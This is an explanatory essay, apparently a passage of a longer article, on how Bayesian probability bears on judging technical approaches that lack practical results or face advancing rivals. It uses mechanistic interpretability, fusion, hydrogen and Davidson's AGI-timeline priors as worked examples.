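# Whether a technical approach's lack of practical results, or progress in rival approaches, is evidence against its future success

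## The question and the probability theory it needs

Researchers, funders and forecasters often have to judge a technical approach years before it has either worked or plainly failed. An approach is a distinct route to a goal, with its own methods and researchers. Nuclear fusion and wind power, for example, are rival approaches to low-carbon electricity. To judge an approach early, people look at whether it has practical results yet (uses that work outside its own theory and demonstrations) and at how fast its rivals are progressing. They usually give a low chance of success to an approach that has no practical results while its rivals advance. Judging whether that estimate is justified requires a definition of "success" and some elementary probability theory.

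AI research supplies a typical case. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer an AI model by finding the particular neurons and circuits that carry out a task. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reviews more than a decade of such work and calls the returns "roughly nonexistent". It recommends a rival approach, representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. The commentary credits this approach with making models more honest and harder to attack, and its advice is to scale down the resources for mechanistic interpretability and "assume it will not work out".

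The commentary also makes an argument from principle that doesn't depend on the track record: a large model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would probably leave out too much. The inference from the track record is separate, and people make it about all sorts of technologies. They conclude that an approach has poor prospects because it has gone ten years without applications and a rival is on the rise.

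### Three claims behind "it will succeed"

Someone who dismisses an approach may be denying that it can work at all, that it will work by a given date, or that it will reach the goal before its rivals. The interpretability dispute involves all three questions. The worry about terabytes concerns whether mechanistic explanation can work at all. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which is a claim about a date. AI Frontiers adds that safety research can make significant progress without mechanistic understanding, which is a point about which approach will reach the goal first.

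These claims differ in strength. An approach that works by 2040 can work, and so can an approach that beats its rivals, so the probability that it can work is at least as high as the probability of either of those. Between the date and the race there is no such ordering. An approach might win the race in 2090, or work in 2035, a year behind a rival. A confident "no" about the date or the race therefore leaves the question of whether the approach can work wide open. (An approach can also be perfectly workable and never work, because everyone stopped paying for it.)

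Writers on energy and transport often sound as if they are judging whether a technology can work when they are arguing about when it will arrive or whether a rival will get there first. Plötz (2022), in *Hydrogen technology is unlikely to play a major role*, argues that better batteries and faster charging could soon make hydrogen fuel-cell vehicles "superfluous" on the roads. That could happen even if fuel cells work. The Conversation's *Limitless power arriving too late* argues against relying on fusion partly because it could come too late for plans such as the United Kingdom's, which was to have zero-emissions electricity within twelve years. Fusion could miss that deadline and still power grids in the next century. If a rival reaches the goal tomorrow, the probability that approach B (the one in question) gets there first drops to zero, but the probability that B can work may not change.

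One observation can even push two claims in opposite directions. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, set people a problem about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one by one. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 0.80 to 0.67, but the chance that it is in the very next drawer has risen from 0.10 to 0.17. After seven, both stand at 0.33. In general, with *n* drawers, a starting probability *L* that the letter is in the desk, and *i* drawers already empty, the two chances are

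$$P(\text{in the desk})=\frac{L(n-i)}{n-iL},\qquad P(\text{in the next drawer})=\frac{L}{n-iL}.$$

Each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is not in any of the drawers. It also means the remaining probability is divided among fewer drawers. The second effect is larger, so each unopened drawer becomes more likely to contain the letter.

If "in the desk" stands for "this approach can work" and "in the next drawer" stands for "it will work in the next few years", a decade of failure can lower the probability that the approach can work while raising the probability that it will work in the next few years. The analogy is loose, because nobody knows how many drawers a research programme has, or whether the unopened ones are as promising as the rest. Still, whether an approach's prospects have improved or worsened depends on whether "prospects" means its chance of ever working or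 its chance of working soon.

The effect of a lack of results on a forecast depends on the period the forecast covers. In a companion problem from Falk and colleagues, a traveller waits at half past eleven for a bus that has a 60% chance of still running and, if it is running, will come before midnight. If no bus has come by 11:55, the chance that it comes before midnight has fallen from 0.60 to 0.20, but the chance that it comes in the next five minutes has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. "By 2040" is a fixed deadline like midnight, with less time left every year, while "within ten years", asked afresh each January, is a moving window like the next five minutes. A forecaster who switches between them can make the same lack of results look like good or bad news.

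### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Once the claim is fixed, we can call it H and call a possible observation E. The prior is the probability a person gives H before taking E into account. The posterior is the probability they give H afterwards, written P(H | E) and read "the probability of H given E". The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false.

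Bayes' theorem connects the three, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

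The proof starts from the definition of P(H | E) as P(H and E) divided by P(E). Since P(H and E) equals P(H) times P(E | H), P(H | E) equals P(H) times P(E | H) divided by P(E). The same formula holds with "not H" in place of H, and dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(E).

An observation E is evidence for a claim H exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. It isn't enough for E to be probable if H is true, since E may be just as probable if H is false.

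Suppose, as an invented example, that approach B has a prior probability of 0.30 of reaching its goal by 2050. The probability that it produces a practical result in the next five years is 0.6 if it will reach the goal by 2050 and 0.2 if it will not. A practical result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which raises the odds of success from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 0.56. The lack of a result has a probability of 0.4 if B will succeed and 0.8 if it will not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. This lowers the odds from 3:7 to 3:14, a probability of 0.18.

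Some people find this easier with whole numbers. Imagine a thousand approaches that match this description:

| | Will succeed by 2050 | Will not | Total | Share that will succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in five years | 180 | 140 | 320 | 0.56 |
| No progress in five years | 120 | 560 | 680 | 0.18 |
| All | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.30 |

In practice, people are rarely certain whether E happened. AI Frontiers lists several interpretability findings that caused excitement and then, in its view, did not hold up, and at the time it would have been hard to say whether any of them was a practical result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's method for such cases, which is to average the posterior given E and the posterior given not-E, weighting them by how probable E and not-E now seem. A person who is only half convinced that approach B's latest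 result is a genuine practical result should move from 0.30 to about 0.37, rather than to the 0.56 that certainty would justify.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Much of the later argument depends on the rule in the bottom row of the table. Before the five years are up, the person doesn't know which posterior they will end with, but they do know that progress has a probability of 0.32 and no progress a probability of 0.68. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.30, which is the prior.

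This always happens. H is true either together with E or together with the absence of E, so the law of total probability gives

$$P(H)=P(H\text{ and }E)+P(H\text{ and not }E).$$

Each term on the right is a posterior multiplied by the probability of the observation that would produce it, and substituting gives

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E).$$

The prior equals the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the observation that would lead to it. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and it holds for two or more possible observations, provided that exactly one of them must occur.

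The name comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning. He claimed credit only for the name, since mathematicians already had the result. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, lists its other names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky opens with an example from a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In the trials Spee described, accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. The accusers became more confident whatever they saw, which is inconsistent with probability theory because if fear is evidence of guilt,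 calm must be evidence of innocence.

Therefore, nobody can plan an investigation that will, on average, raise their confidence in a claim. They can, however, choose how much the result will change their confidence. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a ball that has a 50% chance of being under a certain cup. Lifting the cup will change the probability to either 0% or 100%, but the average of the two is still 50%.

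### Direction and size

You can be fairly sure which way a belief will move without breaking the rule, though people often shorten it to "you can't predict which way your beliefs will move". Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) explains this with the example of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. A counterexample could turn up at any time and would destroy the belief, but it probably won't. Each time it doesn't, the belief should rise a little, so the believer can be fairly sure of the direction in advance.

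Suppose the law has a prior probability of 0.95, and a year's search has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample if the law is false and no chance if it is true. The chance of finding one this year is then 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the probability of the law rises from 0.95 to about 0.955. The nearly certain gain of about half a percentage point exactly balances the very unlikely loss of 95 points. The rule requires the size of the possible rise times its probability to equal the size of the possible fall times its probability. For approach B, the possible rise is a little more than twice as large as the possible fall, and the fall is a little more than twice as likely.

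For long-shot research, the pattern is often the reverse of Demski's law. Suppose the prior for approach B is still 0.30, but visible progress is rare, with a probability of 0.06 if the approach will succeed and 0.02 if it will not. The likelihood ratio for progress is still 3, so progress would still raise the probability of success to 0.56. But progress now has only about a 3% chance of occurring, and its absence lowers the probability of success only to 0.29. Anyone with these estimates should be 97% confident that they will end the period slightly more pessimistic than they began. They are still right not to lower their estimate in advance, because the small chance of a large rise offsets the likely small fall.

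Demski warns that observing E must be balanced against *not observing* E, which is different from observing that E is false. He sometimes asks himself whether he is dreaming, looks around, and concludes that he is awake. He almost never manages to run this check while asleep, so it can hardly ever return "dreaming", but it is still a good check because he is much more likely to complete it when he is awake. In research, hearing of no application is different from hearing that someone tried to build one and failed. A person who reads the news about approach B has to balance "I saw a report of a practical result" against "I saw no such report", and the second covers cases where a firm kept its result quiet as well as cases where there was none.

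### What the rule leaves open

Conservation of expected evidence constrains one person's probabilities at one time. A commenter named Barkley objected under Yudkowsky's essay that equations which hold at a single moment don't describe what happens when news arrives. Yudkowsky answered that if a person sees E tomorrow, their new probability for H ought to be today's P(H | E). Philosophers call this principle conditioning. It doesn't follow from the equation alone, but most users of Bayes' theorem accept it.

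The equation also does not hold when one person uses their own probabilities to predict another's confidence. Suppose an enthusiast gives approach B a prior of 0.80, the sceptic gives it 0.30, and they agree on both likelihoods. The enthusiast's confidence will rise to 0.92 if there is progress and fall to 0.67 if there is not. The sceptic gives progress a probability of only 0.32 and so expects the enthusiast's confidence to fall to about 0.75 on average. By the same arithmetic, the enthusiast expects the sceptic's confidence to rise, though both obey the rule.

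The most important limit of conservation of expected evidence is that it does not determine whether progress should raise or lower the probability of success. Suppose the two likelihoods in the original example were swapped, so that progress has a probability of 0.2 if approach B will succeed and 0.6 if it will not. Progress would then lower the probability of success from 0.30 to 0.125, and no progress would raise it to 0.46. The weighted average would still be 0.30. These strange opinions satisfy the rule just as well as ordinary ones, so the rule alone cannot support the argument that stagnation should count in an approach's favour, or the more familiar view that it should count against.

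Probability theory does not allow someone to count both an outcome and its opposite as evidence for the same theory, as the accusers Spee described did, but a theory's predictions can depend on other conditions. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that global warming predicts a hotter Europe unless it diverts the Gulf Stream, in which case it predicts a colder one. Heat with the current in place and cold with the current diverted can both be evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky accepted this so long as the extra detail is observable and the theorist specifies it in advance. A defender of approach B may likewise interpret five years without results differently depending on whether its researchers had money and staff or had neither. But they have to say so before the five years are up and justify the likelihoods they choose using what is known about research of that kind.

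## When a lack of practical results is evidence against an approach

If a practical result would raise the probability that an approach can work, the lack of one must lower it. This follows from conservation of expected evidence. The size of the drop depends on how likely a result was by now if the approach can work. The drop is often too small to matter, which is why the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is attractive, even though it is false when taken literally.

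In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) uses fossils to examine the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." A fossil halfway in form between two living species is evidence that the species share an ancestor. Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, so whether failing to find such a fossil is evidence against a shared ancestor depends on how probable that failure is if the species share one and how probable it is if they don't.

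Suppose, with invented numbers, that the halfway creatures certainly lived if there was a shared ancestor and had a 50% chance of living if there was not. Suppose also that if they lived, collectors had a 1% chance of finding a fossil of one. Finding a fossil then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.005 = 2 in favour of a shared ancestor. Finding none has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.995, which is almost exactly 1. If collectors instead had a 90% chance of finding a fossil, a find would still have a ratio of 2. Finding none would then have a ratio of 0.1 / 0.55, or 0.18, which is fairly strong evidence against a shared ancestor. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, where he says that fossils form so rarely that gaps in the record prove very little.

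Twenty years without practical use is therefore an argument against an approach only if there is also reason to think that a workable approach would probably have produced an application by then.

### The waiting model

A simple model shows how the two halves combine. Let *p* be the prior probability that approach B can work. If it can, it has the same chance *q* of producing its first practical result in any given year. If it can't, it never produces one. A year without a result then has a probability of 1 − *q* if B can work and 1 if it cannot, so each empty year multiplies the odds that B can work by 1 − *q*. After *n* empty years,

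$$P(\text{B can work}\mid n\text{ empty years})=\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n+1-p}.$$

To get the chance of a result in the next 20 years, multiply this posterior by 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰, which is the chance that a workable approach produces a result in that time. With *p* = 0.5, the model gives these values:

| Empty years so far | *q* = 5%: can work | *q* = 5%: result in next 20 years | *q* = 0.5%: can work | *q* = 0.5%: result in next 20 years |
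|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.45 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.38 | 0.036 |

If a workable B would have a 5% chance of producing results each year, twenty years without results roughly halve the probability that B can work. If the yearly chance would be 0.5%, the same twenty years barely change that probability. Two people who agree on the prior and the history can therefore reach very different conclusions because they disagree about *q*, the yearly chance of results.

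If *q* is very small, twenty years without results are only weak evidence that B is unworkable, but B also has little chance of producing a result soon. In the table, a *q* of 0.5% leaves B with a 47% chance of being workable but only a 4.5% chance of producing a result in the next 20 years. With *q* at 5%, B is less likely to be workable but has a 17% chance of a result in the same period. To argue both that B can work and that it will work soon, a defender needs a reason why the yearly chance was low in the past and will be higher from now on.

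In the desk problem by Falk and colleagues, each empty drawer made the next one more promising because the searcher was using up a fixed list of places. In the waiting model nothing is used up, so the chance of a result in the coming year falls steadily, from 2.5% at the start to 1.3% after twenty years without a result when *q* is 5%. A programme that is working through a known, finite list of candidate materials resembles the desk problem, while one whose researchers don't know how many ideas they have left is closer to the waiting model.

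### When nobody knows the yearly chance

In practice *q* is unknown, and this can change the answer considerably. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if B can work, *q* is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. After 20 years without results, the probability that B can work is 0.39, between the two columns in the table. It falls to 0.32 after 40 years and 0.23 after a century, whereas a forecaster certain that *q* is 5% would put it at 0.006 after a century.

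The decline slows because the empty years are also evidence about *q*. A fast, workable approach would probably have produced something in 20 years, so the lack of results makes both "slow" and "unworkable" more likely. After those 20 years, the forecaster gives the slow value a 72% probability, assuming B can work at all. Each further empty year is then less surprising, and so is weaker evidence that B cannot work. The forecast for the next 20 years falls from 0.18 to about 0.10, a larger proportional drop than in the probability that B can work.

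An approach with a long record of no results may still have a real chance of working eventually, but little chance of working soon. The first decades of failure are usually stronger evidence against it than later ones, unless something happens that should have made results easier to get.

### A steady decline in confidence

Anyone using this model can be fairly sure that their confidence will fall slightly over the coming year. As with the long-shot research described earlier, this doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because a small chance of a large rise offsets the likely fall.

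With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 5%, the forecaster has a 32% chance of seeing a result within 20 years, which would raise their estimate to 1, and a 68% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 0.26. The weighted average is still 0.5. Someone who lowers their estimate to 0.26 at the start ignores the 32% chance of a result, and if they lower it again as years pass without one, they count the same years twice.

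A good forecaster's prediction would therefore slip a little every January while they wait for an event that could happen in any year, so the slips aren't evidence that the forecaster is slow to accept bad news. Testing for that slowness requires checking many of their forecasts against outcomes to see whether the things they called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time.

### Davidson's method for learning from failed attempts

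To use the waiting model, someone has to choose a value, or a spread of values, for *q*. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works through a method for doing this. Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and who heard once a year how much effort had gone into the field and whether it had succeeded. He then asked what that person should have believed in 2021.

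Davidson starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which assumes beforehand that the unknown chance of success is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After *n* failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success under this rule. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, the 64 failures up to 2020 imply a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

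Laplace's rule is too optimistic about the start of AGI research in 1956. It gives the first year a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance, which nobody should have believed about an ambitious research project. This optimism carries over into the rule's later forecasts. The results also depend on how one counts attempts. Counting by the month instead of by the year raises the chance for the first ten years to 99%.

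Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster has to defend. Call it 1/*N*. A further number, *v*, controls how fast the forecaster learns from failure. After *n* failures, the chance of success at the next attempt is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

Davidson calls *v* the number of "virtual successes" because the formula treats the forecaster's initial opinion as the result of imaginary earlier attempts. A small *v* suits someone who thinks the goal will prove either very easy or very hard, which makes early failure highly informative. A large *v* suits someone who is already confident about the difficulty. If the chance of success on the first attempt is 1/100, fifty failures reduce the chance on the next attempt to 1/600 when *v* is 0.1 and to 1/105 when *v* is 10. Davidson finds both changes unreasonable for AGI and prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

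With *v* = 1, the chance of failing at the next attempt is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). Most terms cancel when these fractions are multiplied over the next *m* attempts, so the chance of at least one success is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The third column below shows this chance for the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. The last column shows the results of a variant in which Davidson starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible.

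| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next year after 64 failures | Chance in the next 16 years | Probability of "impossible" after 64 failures, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/74 | 18% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 23% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 21% |

After 64 years without AGI, someone who expected quick success has to change their mind a great deal, but hardly at all if they always thought the problem would take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 could not by themselves justify a very low forecast for 2036. A forecast of 1% or 2% had to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it was extremely hard.

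This applies well beyond AGI. When a critic says an approach has a 1% chance of producing anything in the next decade because it has produced nothing in the last five decades, most of the pessimism probably comes from the critic's opinion of the approach itself. That opinion may be right, but the critic should argue for it directly.

Davidson looks at several groups of comparable cases to choose the first-trial probability. One is ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He lists eleven, with a median completion time of 75 years, and adjusts for the list containing only successes. Another is well-known mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 each year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. If a project closely resembles many finished ones that all took a similar time,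 he thinks one should use those durations instead of this method.

A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. This is a fair objection to treating research as a series of separate attempts. Davidson answers that the model doesn't need that assumption, because its formulas amount to a probability distribution over the total time or effort that success will take, and one can estimate that distribution directly. Estimating the chance of success within 50 years is easier than estimating it for the first year, and the answer determines the first-trial probability. The choice of first-trial probability is still subjective, and it affects the final forecast more than any other input.

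### Little effort

Years are a poor measure of how much work has gone into an approach. Twenty years of work by five people is 100 researcher-years, while twenty years by two hundred people is 4,000. Suppose that, if approach B can work, each researcher-year has a 0.05% chance of producing a practical result, and that the prior probability that B can work is again 0.5. That probability falls to 0.49 after 100 researcher-years without a practical result, and to 0.12 after 4,000.

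Davidson considers an extreme case of the problem by supposing that the attempt to automate human work began in 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, almost seven thousand years of failure before 1956 reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But people did very little research in a Bronze Age year. When Davidson weights years by the technological progress made in them, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and with his central first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast returns to 3.1%.

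Counting researcher-years also has a weakness, since the thousandth researcher in a field probably adds less than the tenth. Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one attempt. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then counts as about 70 attempts, the same as going from 2,000 to 4,000. A field growing at a steady rate makes the same number of attempts each year, and a faster-growing field makes more. This change of unit raised his central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%, because he estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. A year of failure is stronger evidence against success in a fast-growing field, but the field will also make many more attempts in the future, so the forecast can still rise.

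Someone who defends an approach by saying that little effort has gone into it should be able to produce headcounts, budgets and a list of serious attempts to build an application, excluding papers about the theory. It also helps to know how much effort similar approaches needed before their first results. If the effort was small because a recession or a change of government cut funding, that is not evidence about whether the approach can work. But if people left because they had tried to build things and failed, those failures are evidence against it, and the judgement of the well-informed people who left may be too.

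Showing that an approach lacks results because few people have worked on it does not justify an optimistic forecast. If the five researchers in the example carry on alone, the chance of a result in the next 20 years is about 2%. If two hundred people take up the work, it is 42%, assuming that each is as productive as each of the original five. The lack of past effort is an argument for funding approach B, but it is a reason to expect success only if someone provides the funds.

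### Thresholds

Some approaches cannot produce anything useful until another quantity, such as computing power or the purity of a material, reaches a certain level. Neural networks are the usual example. Below that level, workable and unworkable approaches alike produce nothing useful, so a year without practical results isn't evidence for or against an approach.

Sober discusses an example of this from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. If a net cannot hold fish shorter than ten inches, catching only longer fish is not evidence about whether the lake has shorter ones, because the net would bring up the same catch either way.

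Suppose approach B has gone 20 years without results, but a necessary component became available only five years ago. If the prior probability that B can work is 0.5, and B would have a 5% chance of producing results each year if it can work (*q* = 5%), then counting only the last five years lowers the probability to 0.44, whereas counting all 20 would lower it to 0.26. But the forecaster must then count every year from now on, and another 15 years without results would also bring the probability down to 0.26.

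Davidson calls the date from which failures begin to count the "regime start-time". He mainly uses 1956, but he also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable with a human brain's became affordable. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, the later date raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. If it is 1/1000, both dates give 1.5%. Ignoring the earlier failures raises the forecast noticeably only if the first-trial probability was high enough for those failures to have lowered it much.

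A goal that needs several parts at once has a more gradual threshold. Davidson tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each of uncertain difficulty, and nobody knows how many are complete. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts close to zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. When he set the models to agree on the chance of success within a century, the yearly chance was lower in the several-part models than in the simple model for the first 25 to 50 years, and higher after that. Failure in the first decade is therefore weak evidence against an approach that needs several parts, even if no single quantity is limiting it.

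Defenders of an approach can always claim that its threshold is a little further off. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that B, if workable, is still below its threshold after 20 years without practical results. Under the waiting model, the probability that B can work is then 40%. The probability that B is still below its threshold, if it can work, has risen from 50% to 74% because no results have appeared. That inference is legitimate, but someone who repeats it every decade will always have a reason to keep waiting.

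To make a threshold convincing, the defender should name the quantity and its approximate level before the approach gets there. They should also have grounds for that level other than the failures it is meant to excuse, such as a calculation from physics or a measured trend in which performance improves as the quantity grows. Finally, they should say how soon after crossing the threshold they would expect results. If they can't, *q* is so vague that they will learn almost nothing from future failures.

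### Intermediate results

Researchers can make progress without producing any applications. A prototype may run longer each year, or a theory may correctly predict the outcome of an experiment. Davidson deliberately leaves such evidence out of his method, and he lists the omission among its weaknesses. When researchers can measure the rate of progress towards a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip, he thinks extrapolating the trend is often more useful than counting failures.

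In the waiting model, an intermediate result multiplies the odds that an approach can work by the result's likelihood ratio. Suppose that 20 years without applications, at *q* = 5%, have lowered the probability that approach B can work from 0.50 to 0.26. Its researchers have also reached a milestone that, given the lack of applications, had a 60% chance of being reached if B can work and a 20% chance if it can't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the probability rises to 0.52, slightly above its starting value.

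Much apparent progress would have happened even if the approach were hopeless. Any funded group of clever people will publish papers, prove theorems and give successful demonstrations under conditions they choose. If they would have done so almost as readily with a hopeless approach, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so these results are only weak evidence that the approach will work. A milestone is stronger evidence if researchers named it in advance, if similar milestones came before applications in comparable fields, and if people with no stake in the approach have reproduced it. Reaching a milestone that every working version of the approach must pass is better evidence than reaching one that merely resembles the goal.

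If an approach should have produced intermediate results by now and has not, their absence is further evidence against it, and may be stronger evidence than the lack of applications. A defender can explain the lack of applications by saying they are 50 years off, but still has to say what results should be visible after ten years.

### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the length of the wait

Philosophers of science have similarly argued about how long scientists may reasonably stick with a theory that is doing badly. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single one. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when observations go against them. The programme is progressive if the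 adjustments predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if not.

The reference entry *Lakatos, Imre* compares two such adjustments. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newtonian astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unknown planet, and observers then found Neptune. When Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century creationist, saw that fossils conflicted with a creation in 4004 BC, he proposed that God had created the fossils along with everything else. Both adjustments rescued a theory, but only the Newtonian one made a prediction that could have failed, because Gosse's predicted only the fossils that people had already found. A new planet in the right place was far more probable if the Newtonians were right than if they were wrong, so the likelihood ratio strongly favored them.

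Lakatos judged a research programme by its predictions, and these can succeed for decades without a single application. A lack of practical results therefore does not make a programme degenerating. His standard is more useful for judging excuses for that lack. For example, "We need a hundred times more computing power" is an adjustment to the protective belt. It is progressive if it implies that ten times more power will bring a measurable improvement, and the improvement arrives. If it only explains why nothing has worked so far, it resembles Gosse's explanation of fossils, which predicted nothing new.

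In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary. A programme that looks degenerate may be about to enter a long period of success, and if researchers may wait ten years for it to recover, he saw no reason why they may not wait eleven. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, so long as they are honest about its record.

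Part of this objection doesn't apply to the waiting model, which needs no time limit because it has no point at which an approach passes from acceptable to hopeless. Waiting another year is always permissible, but each year without results multiplies the odds by 1 − *q*. At *q* = 5%, the tenth and eleventh such years each reduce the odds by 5%. Feyerabend is right that no single year can refute an approach, but a long run of years without results can still make it very improbable.

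A funder who can put a value on success can also use the model to work out how long to wait for it. Suppose a practical result would be worth 100 times the yearly cost of the research. Another year is then worth paying for as long as the chance of a result in that year is above 1%. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 5%, the chance falls below 1% after 28 years without a result. If a result would be worth 200 times the yearly cost, the limit is 43 years. These limits depend on the funder's situation as much as on the approach. With *q* at 0.5% and a result worth 100 times the yearly cost, the chance in the first year is only 0.25%, so the research would not have been worth starting. A defender who explains decades of failure by saying that *q* was always tiny may therefore have to explain why the work was worth funding.

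Other assumptions lead to other stopping rules. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Letina (2024) models a researcher who can choose among many projects in each period, at most one of which leads to the innovation. In that model, a search that is worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, although it may never succeed. Falling confidence alone therefore doesn't show that researchers should stop. The decision also depends on which projects remain, what they cost and what else the money could fund.

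Feyerabend's objection still largely applies to the choice of *q*. People can use the formula to revise their confidence once they have a view about how quickly results should come, but their views may differ tenfold, and in an unfamiliar field the history of other technologies may not settle who is right. Feyerabend would have expected this. *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick* quotes a passage in which he denies that successful research follows general standards. A believer and a sceptic who both use the waiting model can disagree for a century. However, they can write down their values of *q* now, along with the milestones each expects in the next ten years. If several milestones arrive, a sceptic who predicted none will have to become somewhat more confident in the approach.

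## When progress in rival approaches is evidence against an approach

The waiting model leaves out any rivals to approach B. B's critics usually have one in mind, approach A, and they count its progress as a further reason to doubt B.

Progress in one approach, A, is sometimes evidence against a rival approach, B. It depends on how the two are connected, and on whether B's critics mean that it can't work, that it will be late or that it will lose to A.

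### Races to a single goal

Progress by A nearly always lowers the chance that B gets there first. If a workable B has a chance *q* of succeeding in any given year, and A has a yearly chance *a*, B succeeds in an earlier year than A with probability

$$\frac{q(1-a)}{1-(1-q)(1-a)}.$$

Suppose B has a 50% chance of being workable, *q* is 5%, and forecasters initially give A a 5% chance of success each year. B then has a 24% chance of succeeding first. After a few good years for A, forecasters raise its yearly chance to 15%, which lowers B's chance of succeeding first to 11%. But if A's methods have no bearing on whether B's are sound, B still has a 50% chance of being workable. It also still has a 32% chance of producing a result within 20 years, provided its researchers keep their funding.

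A rival's success is weaker evidence against an approach when more than one approach can succeed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, give the example of cars, which engineers could power with steam, electricity or a combustion engine. Until recently almost every car had a combustion engine, but electric cars turned out to work too. The dominant design also may not be the better one. Klinger and colleagues cite research on nuclear reactors, where early military demand locked the industry into a light-water design that was less suitable for civilian use.

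It also matters whether the rival approaches are competing for the same uses. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on huge data sets, suits advertising because advertisers have so much data. Klinger and colleagues point out that education has less data, and that doctors have more reason than advertisers to worry about a system whose reasoning they can't inspect. A method that does much worse than deep learning in advertising might therefore still be the best one for a hospital.

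### Common drivers

A's progress can also be evidence for B's future success. Both may benefit from a common driver, a factor, such as cheaper computing, that helps several approaches at once. If people are unsure whether the driver is present, A's progress is evidence that it is.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a driver is present. A progresses with probability 0.8 if it is present and 0.2 if it is not. B works with probability 0.5 if it is present and 0.1 if it is not. Before any news about A, the probability that B works is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.30. If A progresses, the probability that the driver is present rises to 0.8, and B's probability becomes

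$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.1=0.42.$$

If A stagnates, the driver's probability falls to 0.2 and B's falls to 0.18. Because A was equally likely to progress or stagnate, B's expected probability is the average of 0.42 and 0.18, which equals the original 0.30, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

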